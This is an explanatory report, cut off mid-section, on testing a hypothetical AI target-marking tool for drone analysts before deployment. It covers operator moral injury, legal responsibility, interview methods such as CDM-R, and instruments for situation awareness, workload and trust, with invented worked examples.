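To rate the likelihood of psychological harm, the army needs evidence from people in similar jobs. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, of whom 78% had viewed battlefield scenes. The average scores for depression and anxiety were significantly below the cut-offs for a diagnosis. This is reassuring about the typical operator, but a few could still have been in serious trouble. The comparison with the cut-offs also doesn't show whether these operators were better or worse off than other soldiers.

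Other studies have found post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in a minority of operators. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15% of remote pilots had it. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites research by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed it within 24 months. The first figure is the share of pilots who had the disorder and the second covers new cases over two years, so they don't show that army crews fare worse.

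Comparisons with other personnel are harder to interpret. Devitt cites research in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of traditionally crewed aircraft. The review finds that drone crews' PTSD rates are similar to those of some combat troops, and sometimes higher. But drone crews may also differ from the other groups in age, selection and working hours, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of watching a strike on a screen.

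None of these figures is a rate of moral injury. Someone can have PTSD without believing they did wrong, and can suffer from guilt without meeting the criteria for PTSD. The figures also don't separate out operators who used a tool like the one in the example, so the army can't use them to predict how many of its analysts will be harmed.

Screening the design can identify some of the conditions that may cause harm. Devitt mentions working alone, irregular shifts, and moving each day between a remote war and family life. The design documents should also show how long an analyst will watch someone before a strike, who will view the aftermath, and how much control the analyst will have over the pace of work, since Cebulla and colleagues connect loss of such control with stress.

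The army can't predict which analysts will suffer a moral injury, because that depends on their beliefs, on whether they think the war is being fought justly, and on how the army treats them after a mistake. Nobody dies in a trial with staged footage, so a calm reaction there is weak evidence of how an analyst will feel after a real strike. The studies of drone crews also don't support a particular limit on safe viewing hours.

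Devitt suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing material each operator sees, or to share it across a team. This makes sense when someone must assess the damage after a strike. Before a strike, the same filter could hide children whose presence should stop the attack. Shielding analysts from the results afterwards also keeps them from learning from their errors. The army could have someone else view the footage and give the analyst a written account.

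### Why courts treat early decisions differently

Faults that an army could have found in a desk review may also have a different legal status from mistakes in battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims over deaths and injuries among British soldiers in Iraq. In one incident, a British tank crew fired on another British tank. The claimants criticised the ministry rather than the soldiers in combat, arguing that it should have provided better training in recognising vehicles, as well as equipment to tell friend from foe and to show crews where they were and which way they were looking.

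The ministry relied on combat immunity, a rule that bars claims of negligence in combat. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, refused to extend it to decisions about training and equipment. He accepted that a court can't sensibly examine whether a soldier in battle should have been more careful, and that the threat of lawsuits should not impede military operations. But when people are training soldiers or equipping tanks, he wrote, "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment".

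He added that it is harder to find someone in the field at fault if earlier policy decisions limited their choices. This resembles the test for a fair duty. In the drone example, the officials who chose the sensor had months to consider the problem with trees, while the analyst may have had a few seconds.

The court decided only that the claims could proceed, not that the ministry had been negligent. The decision was by a majority (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2013). The case concerned duties to soldiers, not to civilians such as the lorry driver. Lord Hope warned courts not to impose unrealistic burdens and gave more protection to high-level procurement decisions that involve political judgement.

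Lord Mance pointed out that a trial would have to examine events on the ground as well. The claimants alleged that an officer had learned about the other tanks some 12 hours before the shooting and failed to pass the information on. Either better equipment or a message from that officer might therefore have prevented the accident. An inquiry into a strike with the marking tool would face the same difficulty, and a dated record of what the testers found and whom they told would help resolve it.

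Devitt uses the judgment to argue that militaries can draw on workplace safety methods before deployment, even though those methods are of limited use in combat.

### Requirements for the marking tool

The army can now turn the main findings into requirements for the tool and its procedures. The numbers below are invented, and a real army would need to work out its own.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold |
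|---|---|---|
| Analysts answer only for errors that they can catch | Share of inserted errors caught in the last hour of a normal shift | At least 90% in each type of terrain |
| Corrections reach the commander in time | Delay between the analyst's correction and the commander's alert | At most one second in 99% of tests |
| Someone with control answers for every task and known fault | Share of entries with a named office that can change the task or fix the fault | 100% |

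Inserted errors are wrong outputs that testers place in a trial to see whether the operator catches them. The argument for requiring a 90% catch rate is that a duty is fair only if a competent and careful person would usually succeed. If half of trained analysts miss an error, a miss is weak evidence about any one analyst's competence or care. If 90% catch it, a miss is unusual enough to justify questions, although it still doesn't prove carelessness. Design B's analysts reach this rate over open ground, so it is achievable, but they catch only 10% of errors under trees.

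The army could still keep the woodland check as a precaution. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and analysts overturn 1% of its right answers, they improve the result as long as they catch more than 9% of its errors. The check may therefore be slightly useful even though it would be unfair to blame anyone when it fails. The 90% threshold doesn't make a strike safe, since one error in ten still gets through. The army needs a separate limit on how often the whole team may be wrong.

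The limit on delay depends on the timing of a strike. Suppose 20 seconds pass between the commander's approval and the weapon's release, and the commander needs 12 seconds to read a correction and cancel. This leaves eight seconds for the analyst to send the correction and the system to deliver it. With a one-second delay, a correction works if the analyst sends it within seven seconds of the approval. With an eight-second delay, no correction sent after the approval would arrive in time. Engineers can repeat this test thousands of times without an operator, so the army can demand 99%. Even if the system passes, the analyst cannot stop a strike in the last 13 seconds before release, and the procedures should not hold the analyst responsible for stopping it then.

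The threshold for named offices is 100% because filling a gap on paper takes little work, and a single gap may leave an analyst with the blame. Naming an office can be a formality, so the office must also have the power and budget to act, and its head must read the finding before signing. For example, an official who has to sign for the problem with trees has a reason to fund a second sensor.

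## Interviewing operators about responsibility at each decision

A desk review can show that an analyst will be unable to catch an error, but testers have to ask analysts to find out what they notice on the screen and when a strike stops feeling like their decision. A broad question such as "did you feel responsible?" invites a broad answer, so testers will learn more by taking an analyst back through one event, decision by decision, with an interview technique that researchers developed with fire commanders.

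### The critical decision method

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe an interview technique for work with high time pressure, a lot of information and changing conditions. They adapted it from J.C. Flanagan's critical incident technique of 1954, adding questions that bring out what experts know. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, set out the procedure in more detail. It has five main parts:

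1. **Choose an event.** The researchers looked for incidents that someone with less experience might have handled badly, and for errors. They preferred incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people remembered vivid ones well after a year or more.
2. **Hear the whole story.** The interviewee describes the event from start to finish, and the interviewer interrupts only to clarify something. This makes the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator.
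3. **Build a timeline and check it.** The interviewer sets out what happened, how long it took and what the person knew at each point. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, provides a template for a shorter version of the method, in which the interviewee corrects the timeline before the detailed questions begin.
4. **Deepen the account.** The interviewer picks out the decision points, which are the moments when the person could have done something else. Set questions then cover what the person noticed, what they were trying to achieve, which other options they considered and what information they lacked.
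5. **Ask what-if questions.** For example, what would have happened if the person had not acted, and where would a novice have gone wrong?

The method suits experts because they often decide without comparing options. Klein and MacGregor describe a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. The commander thought of the usual harness, realised it would not work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought through a third and used it, without weighing one option against another. Klein and MacGregor call this recognition-primed decision making, because recognising a familiar kind of situation brings a typical response to mind. It is better to ask such a person what they saw than to ask for a list of pros and cons, which may be a tidy explanation made up afterwards.

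An analyst who confirms the marking tool's mark in two seconds may be approving it without checking, or may have recognised a type of truck they have seen many times. The system's log looks the same in both cases. In an interview, the analyst who recognised the truck can probably say which features identified it and what would have changed their mind.

### The questions that Devitt adds

Devitt proposes adding questions on responsibility to the critical decision method and calls the result CDM-R. The 16 prompts fall into three groups, paraphrased here.

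| Group | What the interviewer asks | What the answers may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | How responsible did you feel for the decision? At which points did you feel responsible, and at which did you not? How did you work out which person or system was responsible? | Where operators detach from a decision or take too much of it on themselves |
| Agency and autonomy | How far was the decision yours? At which points were you free to apply your own considerations? | Pressure from the tool, the procedure or superiors |
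| Capability | Did you have the skills, knowledge and abilities to make the decision? At which points did you feel capable? | Gaps in training, and controls that are hard to use |

In each group, the interviewer also asks what made the feeling strong, exactly when it stopped, and which features affected it. Knowing when it stopped is especially useful to designers, who can look up what was on the screen at that moment.

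The interview covers agency and capability, two of the three conditions for moral responsibility. To cover the third, knowledge of the circumstances, Devitt pairs the interview with an existing measure of situation awareness. Situation awareness is how well someone perceives what is going on, understands it and predicts what will happen next.

Devitt's wording leaves operators to identify the decision points where they felt responsible. Testers would do better to ask about every decision point on the timeline, because an analyst who stopped caring about a decision may not think to mention it.

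The answers all describe feelings, which can be wrong. An analyst may feel free to refuse only because they have never tried, or feel capable of catching errors while missing half of them. Before diagnosing moral disengagement or a moral crumple zone, testers therefore need to compare the answers with what happened.

Devitt suggests the answers may also predict how reviewers would assign responsibility after an incident. This seems doubtful, because an operator's feelings are poor evidence of what other people would think.

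Questions about specific features are likely to produce more useful answers than questions about "the AI". *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between support systems that recommend decisions, alert users or restrict dangerous actions, and suggests that wrong recommendations might undermine the purpose of human oversight. An analyst might feel free to ignore an alert but not a recommendation that the commander can also see. Interviewers could also borrow two questions from Hoffman's templates: how did you know whether to trust the guidance, and has the equipment ever indicated one thing when your own judgement suggested another?

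### Using simulated events before deployment

Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* explains that the method normally relies on real events. Before deployment, nobody has used the marking tool in a real operation, so testers have to stage an event and interview the analyst afterwards.

Research published by the Australian Army Research Centre shows one way to stage it. The researchers filmed soldiers, vehicles and objects, then added labels like those of an AI vision system. Trainee officers watched the clips on a screen that mimicked the controls of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot. In another article from the Centre, the researchers explain that they monitored participants' choices because earlier work had relied on surveys alone. For the same reason, CDM-R should follow an event that testers have watched and recorded.

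In a simulation, unlike a real incident, testers know what each vehicle is, can give every analyst the same event and can pause it at any moment. But because nobody dies in a simulation, a comparison between two decisions in the same run is more trustworthy than the overall level of responsibility analysts report.

Testers should interview analysts about a dull stretch of the shift as well as a difficult strike. Klein and MacGregor sought out unusual incidents because these reveal expertise, but moral disengagement may be most likely in routine work, when the tool has been right all morning.

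### An interview about one simulated strike

Suppose the army has built a prototype of the marking tool. It has added a "cannot tell" button and a correction message that reaches the commander within one second. Two hours into a simulated shift, an analyst deals with a civilian lorry. The testers draw up this timeline from the interview and the system's log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The tool marks a lorry, half of which is behind trees |
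| 0:14 | The analyst confirms the mark |
| 0:15 | The screen automatically opens the next mark |
| 0:41 | The lorry drives into the open, and crates of fruit are visible on the back |
| 0:50 | The commander approves a strike |
| 0:53 | The analyst notices the crates in a small overview picture |
| 1:04 | The analyst sends a correction |
| 1:05 | The correction reaches the commander |
| 1:10 | The simulated weapon is released |

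In their first account, the analyst says they saw the crates as soon as the lorry left the trees. The recording shows it took them 12 seconds, and they correct the timeline. The interviewer then asks about three decisions.

| Decision | Responsibility | Agency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the mark (0:14) | Felt: "That one was mine" | Free: "I could have pressed 'cannot tell'" | Capable: "The front looked like an army truck" |
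| Keep watching the lorry (0:15 to 0:53) | Not felt: "Once the picture changed, it was the commander's" | Not free: "The next mark was already waiting" | Not capable: "It was just a dot in the corner" |
| Withdraw the confirmation (0:53 to 1:04) | Felt strongly: "I had to stop it" | Free: "Nobody would have objected" | Not capable: "I couldn't find the way back to that mark" |

The words before each colon are codes, short labels that let testers compare answers from different people. If the interviewer had asked only about responsibility, the second row would suggest that the analyst had stopped caring. The other answers point to a design fault. The procedure makes the analyst answerable until the weapon is released, but the designers built the screen as if the analyst's job ended with the confirmation.

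The timeline shows how the fault delayed the correction. The commander needs 12 seconds to read a correction and cancel the strike, but this one arrived with only five seconds left because the analyst had spent 11 seconds searching the menus. With a "withdraw" button that took two seconds to use, the correction would have arrived at 0:56, leaving 14 seconds, just enough time to cancel the strike.

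Keeping the lorry in view until the strike is over would be better still. When the interviewer asks what would have happened if the screen had not changed, the analyst says they would have kept watching, because the lorry was close to a road. They might then have seen the crates at 0:41, nine seconds before the commander's approval. The analyst is only guessing about their own behaviour, but the army can test the guess by running the same event with a screen that keeps the lorry in view.

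One interview might reflect one person's habits. If nine of 12 analysts say they stopped feeling responsible when the screen changed, the system's design is a much more likely cause.

### Checking that two coders agree

Klein and MacGregor describe their analysis of decision points as "largely inferential", so another researcher might have drawn different conclusions from the same interviews. Testers can check for this by having two people code the answers independently, using written definitions. For example, the coders might apply "not free" when an operator describes something that kept them from acting on their own judgement, but not when the operator lacked the skill to act.

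Suppose two coders decide whether this code applies to each of 100 passages from the interviews.

| | Coder B: "not free" | Coder B: code doesn't apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: "not free" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: code doesn't apply | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages, but some of that agreement could be luck. If each coder had applied the code at random and at the same rate as before, both would have applied it to 7.5% of passages (0.30 × 0.25), and neither would have applied it to 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75). They would have agreed 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders improved on chance, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

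kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, or about 0.63

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. A common rule of thumb calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", although the boundaries are arbitrary. A score of 0.63 is good enough to find the decision points where analysts most often felt constrained, so that engineers can investigate them, but not to judge an individual analyst on a single passage. At least one coder applied "not free" to 35 passages, but both did so for only 20 of them.

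The score is also uncertain. If the 100 passages were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.80, but it is probably wider because several passages come from the same person. The coders should discuss the 15 passages they disagreed on, tighten the definition and then code a new set. Even if they agreed perfectly, both could misunderstand what analysts mean by "my decision".

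### The evidence for CDM-R

Devitt's chapter proposes CDM-R but reports no trial of it. Devitt now uses the name S. Kate Conroy, as a profile by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government confirms. There appears to be no published trial of CDM-R under either name, or by anyone else. In June 2026, Conroy was about to head the Australian government's AI Safety Institute while continuing to lead work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026).

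By 1988, researchers had already used the original method with firefighters, paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers, among others. In the paramedic study, they compiled the cues that experienced crews used to recognise heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared. The cues became the basis for a training video. Klein and MacGregor report that interviewees were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts.

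This record supports using the method to learn what experts notice, but not to measure responsibility. Klein and MacGregor think people liked the interviews partly because they could tell the stories they were proudest of. An analyst asked to explain when they stopped feeling answerable for a strike has less to be proud of and more reason to hold back. Until someone validates CDM-R, an army should use it to find possible faults and confirm them by other means, and should not pass or fail a design on the answers alone.

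### Reducing errors and bias in the answers

Memory is less of a problem after a simulation than after a real incident, because testers can interview the analyst within minutes and replay the recording. They should still hear the analyst's own account first, because a replay can show things the analyst didn't notice at the time but may then sincerely "remember" seeing. Some of what testers want to know may never have been conscious. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to get experts to name the cues behind quick, recognition-based decisions. If an analyst can't explain a quick confirmation, that doesn't prove they weren't paying attention.

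Hindsight can change the answers too. By the end of the simulated strike, the analyst knows the lorry was carrying fruit. They may remember doubts they didn't have at 0:14, or insist that nobody could have known. Testers can pause the event for some analysts at 0:15, before the lorry leaves the trees, and ask about the confirmation. If these analysts describe the decision differently from those who saw the whole event, hindsight is the likely reason. The pause may make the analysts more careful afterwards, so testers should not count the rest of that run as normal performance.

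People may hold back because of rank. An analyst is especially unlikely to say "I confirmed it because the major wanted a target" if the major is in the room. Someone outside the chain of command should interview the analyst and the commander separately, then compare their timelines. The army should also tell both beforehand who will read the transcripts, and keep the answers out of performance reviews. In a team of three analysts, removing names won't hide who said what, so testers may need to combine answers from several teams.

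The wording of a question can suggest the answer. An analyst who is asked exactly when they stopped feeling responsible may feel obliged to name a moment, even if the feeling never changed. Asking which system was responsible implies that a machine can be. A more neutral opening would be "whose decision was this, if anyone's?", followed by questions that depend on the reply. Interviewers can also avoid the ambiguous word "responsible" by asking three separate questions: was it your job to check, did it feel like your decision, and who would have had to explain it afterwards?

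## Measuring awareness, workload and trust with established instruments

The analyst in the simulated strike told the interviewer they saw the crates as soon as the lorry left the trees, but the recording showed a delay of 12 seconds. Testers can check accounts like this with instruments that human factors researchers have used for decades on pilots, drivers and soldiers. These instruments cover two of the three conditions for moral responsibility, which are what a person knew and what they had the capacity to do. Researchers can also measure how far people trust and rely on a machine, which affects how carefully they check it.

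### What the analyst knows about the situation

Salmon, in *Situation awareness measurement*, connects poor situation awareness to friendly fire, such as the British tank incident in Iraq. The best-supported test of its three levels (perceiving, understanding and predicting) is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed. Testers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the situation. They then mark the answers against what was really happening. If they had stopped the simulated strike at 0:45, four seconds after the lorry came into the open, they could have asked:

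| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which of the vehicles you confirmed has moved? | The lorry |
| Understanding | Do you still think it is hostile? | No, it is carrying fruit |
| Predicting | What is the commander about to do? | Approve a strike on it |

An analyst who gets the first question wrong may be looking at a screen that hides the lorry. If they get the first right but the second wrong, they saw the lorry move but didn't realise what the crates meant, so a larger image might not help.

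Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews that covered at least 477 studies, and recommend SAGAT as the current best practice. They stress that testers should follow the published procedure:

- Give each operator three to five practice runs.
- Wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes, chosen at random, between freezes.
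- Use at least two or three freezes in each scenario, none longer than two minutes.
- Ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, covering all three levels.
- Report each level separately instead of adding the scores together.

Fifteen questions in two minutes leave eight seconds for each, so the analyst needs short questions with answers to tap.

Researchers have often used SAGAT where they expected a change, such as a new display, to affect awareness. It detected the expected difference in 85.5% of cases across 152 studies, and in 94% across the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. These figures need some caution, because the researchers may have been wrong to expect a difference. They also come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, which appears in the publication list of her company, SA Technologies. Moens and colleagues note the concern about independence but point out that many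 other researchers carried out the underlying studies.

Critics also object that freezing the task may disturb the awareness that testers want to measure. None of the 11 studies that looked for an effect on performance or workload found any harm. But a question can still act as a reminder. An analyst who has just been asked which confirmed vehicles have moved will probably start watching confirmed vehicles. Testers can check for this effect by running the same scenario without freezes for some analysts and comparing how many errors each group catches. They should use only the uninterrupted runs to decide whether analysts meet the 90% requirement.

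The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze. Testers ask one question at a time while the operator works, with the screens still on, and record both the answer and the response time. Someone who already knows the answer should reply faster than someone who has to search for it. In the drone trial, a tester playing one of the commander's staff could ask over the radio whether the lorry is still under the trees.

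SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, although it sounds less disruptive than SAGAT. It also detected only 64% of expected differences. Operators can put off a question until they are ready, so a busy analyst may answer only in calm moments, leaving testers without data on the busy moments that matter most.

The easiest option is to ask operators to rate their own awareness after the task, as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does. Most studies have found no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT scores. In one study, people who rated their awareness highly on SART were more confident in their answers to factual questions but got fewer of them right. The outcome of the task can also bias the ratings, since people who succeed may decide afterwards that they knew what was going on.

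Self-ratings are still useful alongside a factual test. Suppose two analysts each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but one is unsure of their answers and the other is certain. Only the unsure analyst has a reason to look again before confirming a mark.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so good awareness does not guarantee good decisions. Moens and colleagues also warn that, after an accident, investigators can misuse the concept to accuse people of "losing" situation awareness. The army should decide in advance who may see the scores, as with the log of analysts' decisions.

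### Too much work and too little

An analyst may know that a mark is wrong and still have no time to correct it. The usual way to measure workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people complete during a task or straight after it. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, explains that it has six subscales. Before the study, participants also choose the subscale closer to their own idea of workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times a participant chooses a subscale becomes its weight.

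The table gives invented ratings from one analyst at the end of a busy shift, on a scale from 0 to 100. A high rating for performance means the analyst thinks they did badly.

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 75 | 1 | 75 |
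| Total | | 15 | 1,040 |

The weighted score is 1,040 / 15, or about 69. Many researchers skip the weights and take a simple average, which here is 57. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The simple average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and about the same in the rest. The army should pick one version before the trial, so that nobody can choose the score they prefer afterwards. The separate ratings may be more useful than either overall score. Here they suggest that marks are arriving too fast.

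Hart doubts that anyone can yet name a score above which workload is too high in every job, so testers can't reject a design because of a score of 69 alone. They can compare scores between two versions of the screen, or see whether analysts catch fewer errors as their workload scores rise.

Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) question NASA-TLX itself in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, citing a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In their experiment on a computer task, they found little evidence that NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire measured the same thing, or that either responded reliably to the differences that mattered. The task was not military, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI.

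Testers can also measure spare capacity by adding a small task, such as pressing a key at the sound of a tone. Suppose analysts respond to the tone in 0.6 seconds when one mark arrives each minute, but in 1.5 seconds when ten do. They are probably close to their limit at the higher rate, even if they still catch the errors. Listening and looking draw on partly different mental resources, so an analyst might respond quickly to tones while struggling to keep up with the video. A small light at the edge of the screen would compete more directly with the marks for visual attention.

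Too little work can harm oversight as much as too much. As the Uber investigators noted, people watch reliable automation poorly. Hart reports that a watch-keeping task that seems undemanding can impose an extremely high workload because of boredom. The army should therefore test the quietest hour of a shift as well as the busiest. Some of the quiet runs should leave out the added task, because a tone every few seconds may be enough to keep a bored analyst awake.

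### What trust questionnaires measure

Spare time helps only if the analyst uses it to check the tool. Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on the tool because one expects it to work, while reliance is the act of depending on it. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, note that people may rely on a system they don't trust because they are bored or because the job is too strenuous to do alone.

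Their study uses the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations". The other five concern performance, such as "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". Scores run from 1 to 7. When Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced the scale in 2020, they found the same two groups of statements in a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. TOAST scores also predicted scores on related measures.

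Porter and Fealing then tested whether TOAST predicted behaviour. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings, with optional help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% of the time for the rest. In the first round, trust fell among people with the worse AI and held steady among the others, so the scale did respond to the quality of the system.

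In the next round, participants decided whether to hand over four pictures at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. The researchers measured reliance by how each person's choices changed as the penalty rose. This measure's correlation with the final TOAST score was −0.03, which is close to zero. The researchers suspect that the random order of the penalties obscured a relationship. Participants could earn no more than $2, so the result may not carry over to soldiers. Until someone shows otherwise, though, an army shouldn't assume that analysts with low trust scores will check the tool carefully.

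Researchers also disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposites. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL, 2024) pooled six experiments that used an older questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, and found that trust and distrust formed two separate factors. This is plausible for the marking tool, since an analyst could trust it over open ground and distrust it in woodland. Both attitudes are sensible, but a single score would record them as moderate trust.

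Rewriting the questions to mention woodland could weaken the questionnaire, because *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated trust scale can undermine its validation. Unmodified scales may also have problems. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) rates one questionnaire at 46%, partly because the paper that introduced it never defined trust.

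The US Army has tried to write a trust questionnaire for soldiers who use AI weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop wargame to live firing. Their questions let soldiers compare the AI with a "battle buddy", for example in providing covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties. The answers did not group as the researchers expected for a measure of trust. One group of answers concerned how well the machine followed the mission plan, and another concerned its negligence or danger. The researchers concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they partly blamed confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once.

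Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, instead writes each question for a particular machine and task. In a pilot, "responsivity" scores were higher in the condition that Lee designed to produce high scores. Some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers, however, so the result is preliminary.

Trustworthiness can be confused with trust. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a trustworthiness metric for Pentagon testers, based on the choices developers made while building a system. A tool could score well on this metric even if its analysts refused to use it.

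### When reliance matches accuracy

High trust is good when a tool performs well. The goal is calibrated trust, which means people rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. DoD's guidebook on developmental testing lists calibrated trust among the areas to test early.

Testers can measure calibration from the system's log, as the example of the marking tool shows. The table splits the 10,000 vehicles from Design B into those on open ground, where analysts have a clear view, and those under trees. The invented totals for errors and corrections are the same as before. Reliance is the share of the tool's answers that analysts leave unchanged.

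| | Clear view | Poor view (under trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool right | 8,250 (91.7%) | 750 (75.0%) |
| Answers that analysts leave alone | 8,245 (91.6%) | 965 (96.5%) |
| Right answers left alone | 8,170 of 8,250 (99.0%) | 740 of 750 (98.7%) |
| Wrong answers left alone | 75 of 750 (10.0%) | 225 of 250 (90.0%) |

In the clear view, analysts' reliance on the tool almost exactly matches its accuracy. Under trees, they rely on it more even though it is right less often, and reliance exceeds accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. The overall figures would not have shown this gap, because analysts leave 92.1% of all answers unchanged and the tool is right 90% of the time.

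The two bottom rows matter because an analyst's rate of reliance can match the tool's accuracy by coincidence. An analyst who accepted a random 91.7% of the tool's answers over open ground would match its accuracy exactly, but would also accept 91.7% of its errors. The team would then be right only 84.7% of the time, less often than the tool alone. The real analysts get 98.3% right because most of the answers they overturn are wrong.

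Analysts can't see which marks under trees are wrong, so leaving a mark alone is often the better guess, and the right-hand column is not evidence of laziness. A well-calibrated analyst would use the "cannot tell" button for these marks, but only if they knew that the tool was worse under trees.

### Whether analysts know where the tool fails

Agreeing with the TOAST statement about limitations shows only that an analyst thinks they understand the tool's limitations. Asking the analyst to predict what the tool will do is a better test. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists prediction tasks, interviews and having people think aloud among the ways to examine people's mental models of an AI system, meaning their working ideas of how it behaves. It adds that researchers still have to establish how reliable and valid these methods are.

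Suppose the army shows analysts 40 new clips, 20 over open ground and 20 under trees, and asks them before each mark appears whether the tool will be right. The tool is right on 18 of the open clips and 15 of the wooded ones. An analyst who always answers "right" scores 33 out of 40, or 82.5%, without knowing anything about the tool's limits. The testers should therefore also count how many of the seven failures the analyst predicted, which here is none, and how often the analyst wrongly expected a failure.

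The tool's errors under trees are hard to predict, so few analysts will foresee them all. A simpler question, which the army can reasonably expect them to answer, is how many out of 100 vehicles under trees the tool will get right. The correct answer is 75. If most analysts say 90 or more, the army has failed to tell them about a weakness that its own testers found. It can fix this with training or an on-screen warning, and then fairly expect analysts to use "cannot tell" in woodland.

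The knowledge can also go out of date. The National Academies want user testing before any software update that affects how people interact with the system. An update might improve the marks under trees and worsen them in snow, and experienced analysts would then distrust the tool in the wrong places. Repeating the prediction test would reveal the problem and takes less time than a full trial.

### Combining behaviour, surveys and interviews

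The log records that an analyst let a wrong mark through, but not why. Questionnaires and interviews can suggest a reason if testers link them and the log to the same outcome. Mezzacappa and colleagues gathered this range of evidence with questionnaires, focus groups and cameras clipped to soldiers' uniforms. They followed one group for a month, from before its training until after its exercises, and were still analysing the recordings when they published.

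In the drone trial, the outcome could be whether the team stops a strike on a civilian vehicle under trees. The same failure can have quite different causes:

| What the analyst did | Tests and ratings | Interview | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the wrong mark | Expected the tool to be right under trees | "It hardly ever makes mistakes" | The army hasn't explained the tool's limits |
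| Confirmed the wrong mark | Knew the tool was unreliable there, with a normal workload | "They don't like us pressing 'cannot tell'" | Superiors discourage doubt |
| Confirmed the wrong mark | Knew the tool was unreliable there, under high time pressure | "Six more were waiting" | Marks arrive too fast |
| Corrected it too late | Knew the lorry was civilian | "I couldn't find the way back" | The screen hides earlier marks |

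Averages for the whole trial would hide the differences between these rows. An average TOAST score of 5.8 and a low catch rate in woodland don't show that trust caused the misses, since the analysts who missed the errors may not be the ones who trusted the tool. Testers should give every vehicle a number and label each log entry, SAGAT answer and interview passage with that number where they can. Workload and trust ratings usually cover a longer period, so testers should collect them after each scenario instead of once at the end of the day.

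Analysts should complete NASA-TLX and TOAST before the interview, because spending half an hour discussing one wrong mark could lower their trust in the tool. If the evidence still conflicts, the log is the better guide to what the analyst did. An analyst who claims to check every mark but confirms most of them in under a second may be sincere, so the testers need to find out what the analyst means by "check".

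### What the instruments leave out

An analyst could do well on all these measures and still face a serious responsibility risk. They might answer every SAGAT question correctly, report a moderate workload and rely on the tool only where that is justified, but regard each confirmation as the machine's decision. TOAST includes an item on whether they feel comfortable relying on the tool's information, but none on whether they feel answerable for using it. A higher frustration rating in NASA-TLX could result from guilt or a slow menu.

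These instruments also don't measure agency. A log records that an analyst never overrode the tool on a certain type of mark, but not whether the analyst felt free to. Even a perfect set of scores for the analyst would not show whom the commander, an inquiry or the public would blame for the lorry driver's death.

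## Measuring what the human contributes and who gets blamed

To find a moral crumple zone, testers need to compare the analyst's influence on the outcome with the blame the analyst would receive for a bad one. Standard test programmes measure neither, and they rarely measure how responsible the analyst feels. Researchers have quantified all three, mostly in laboratory experiments with civilians.

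### How much of the outcome depends on the analyst

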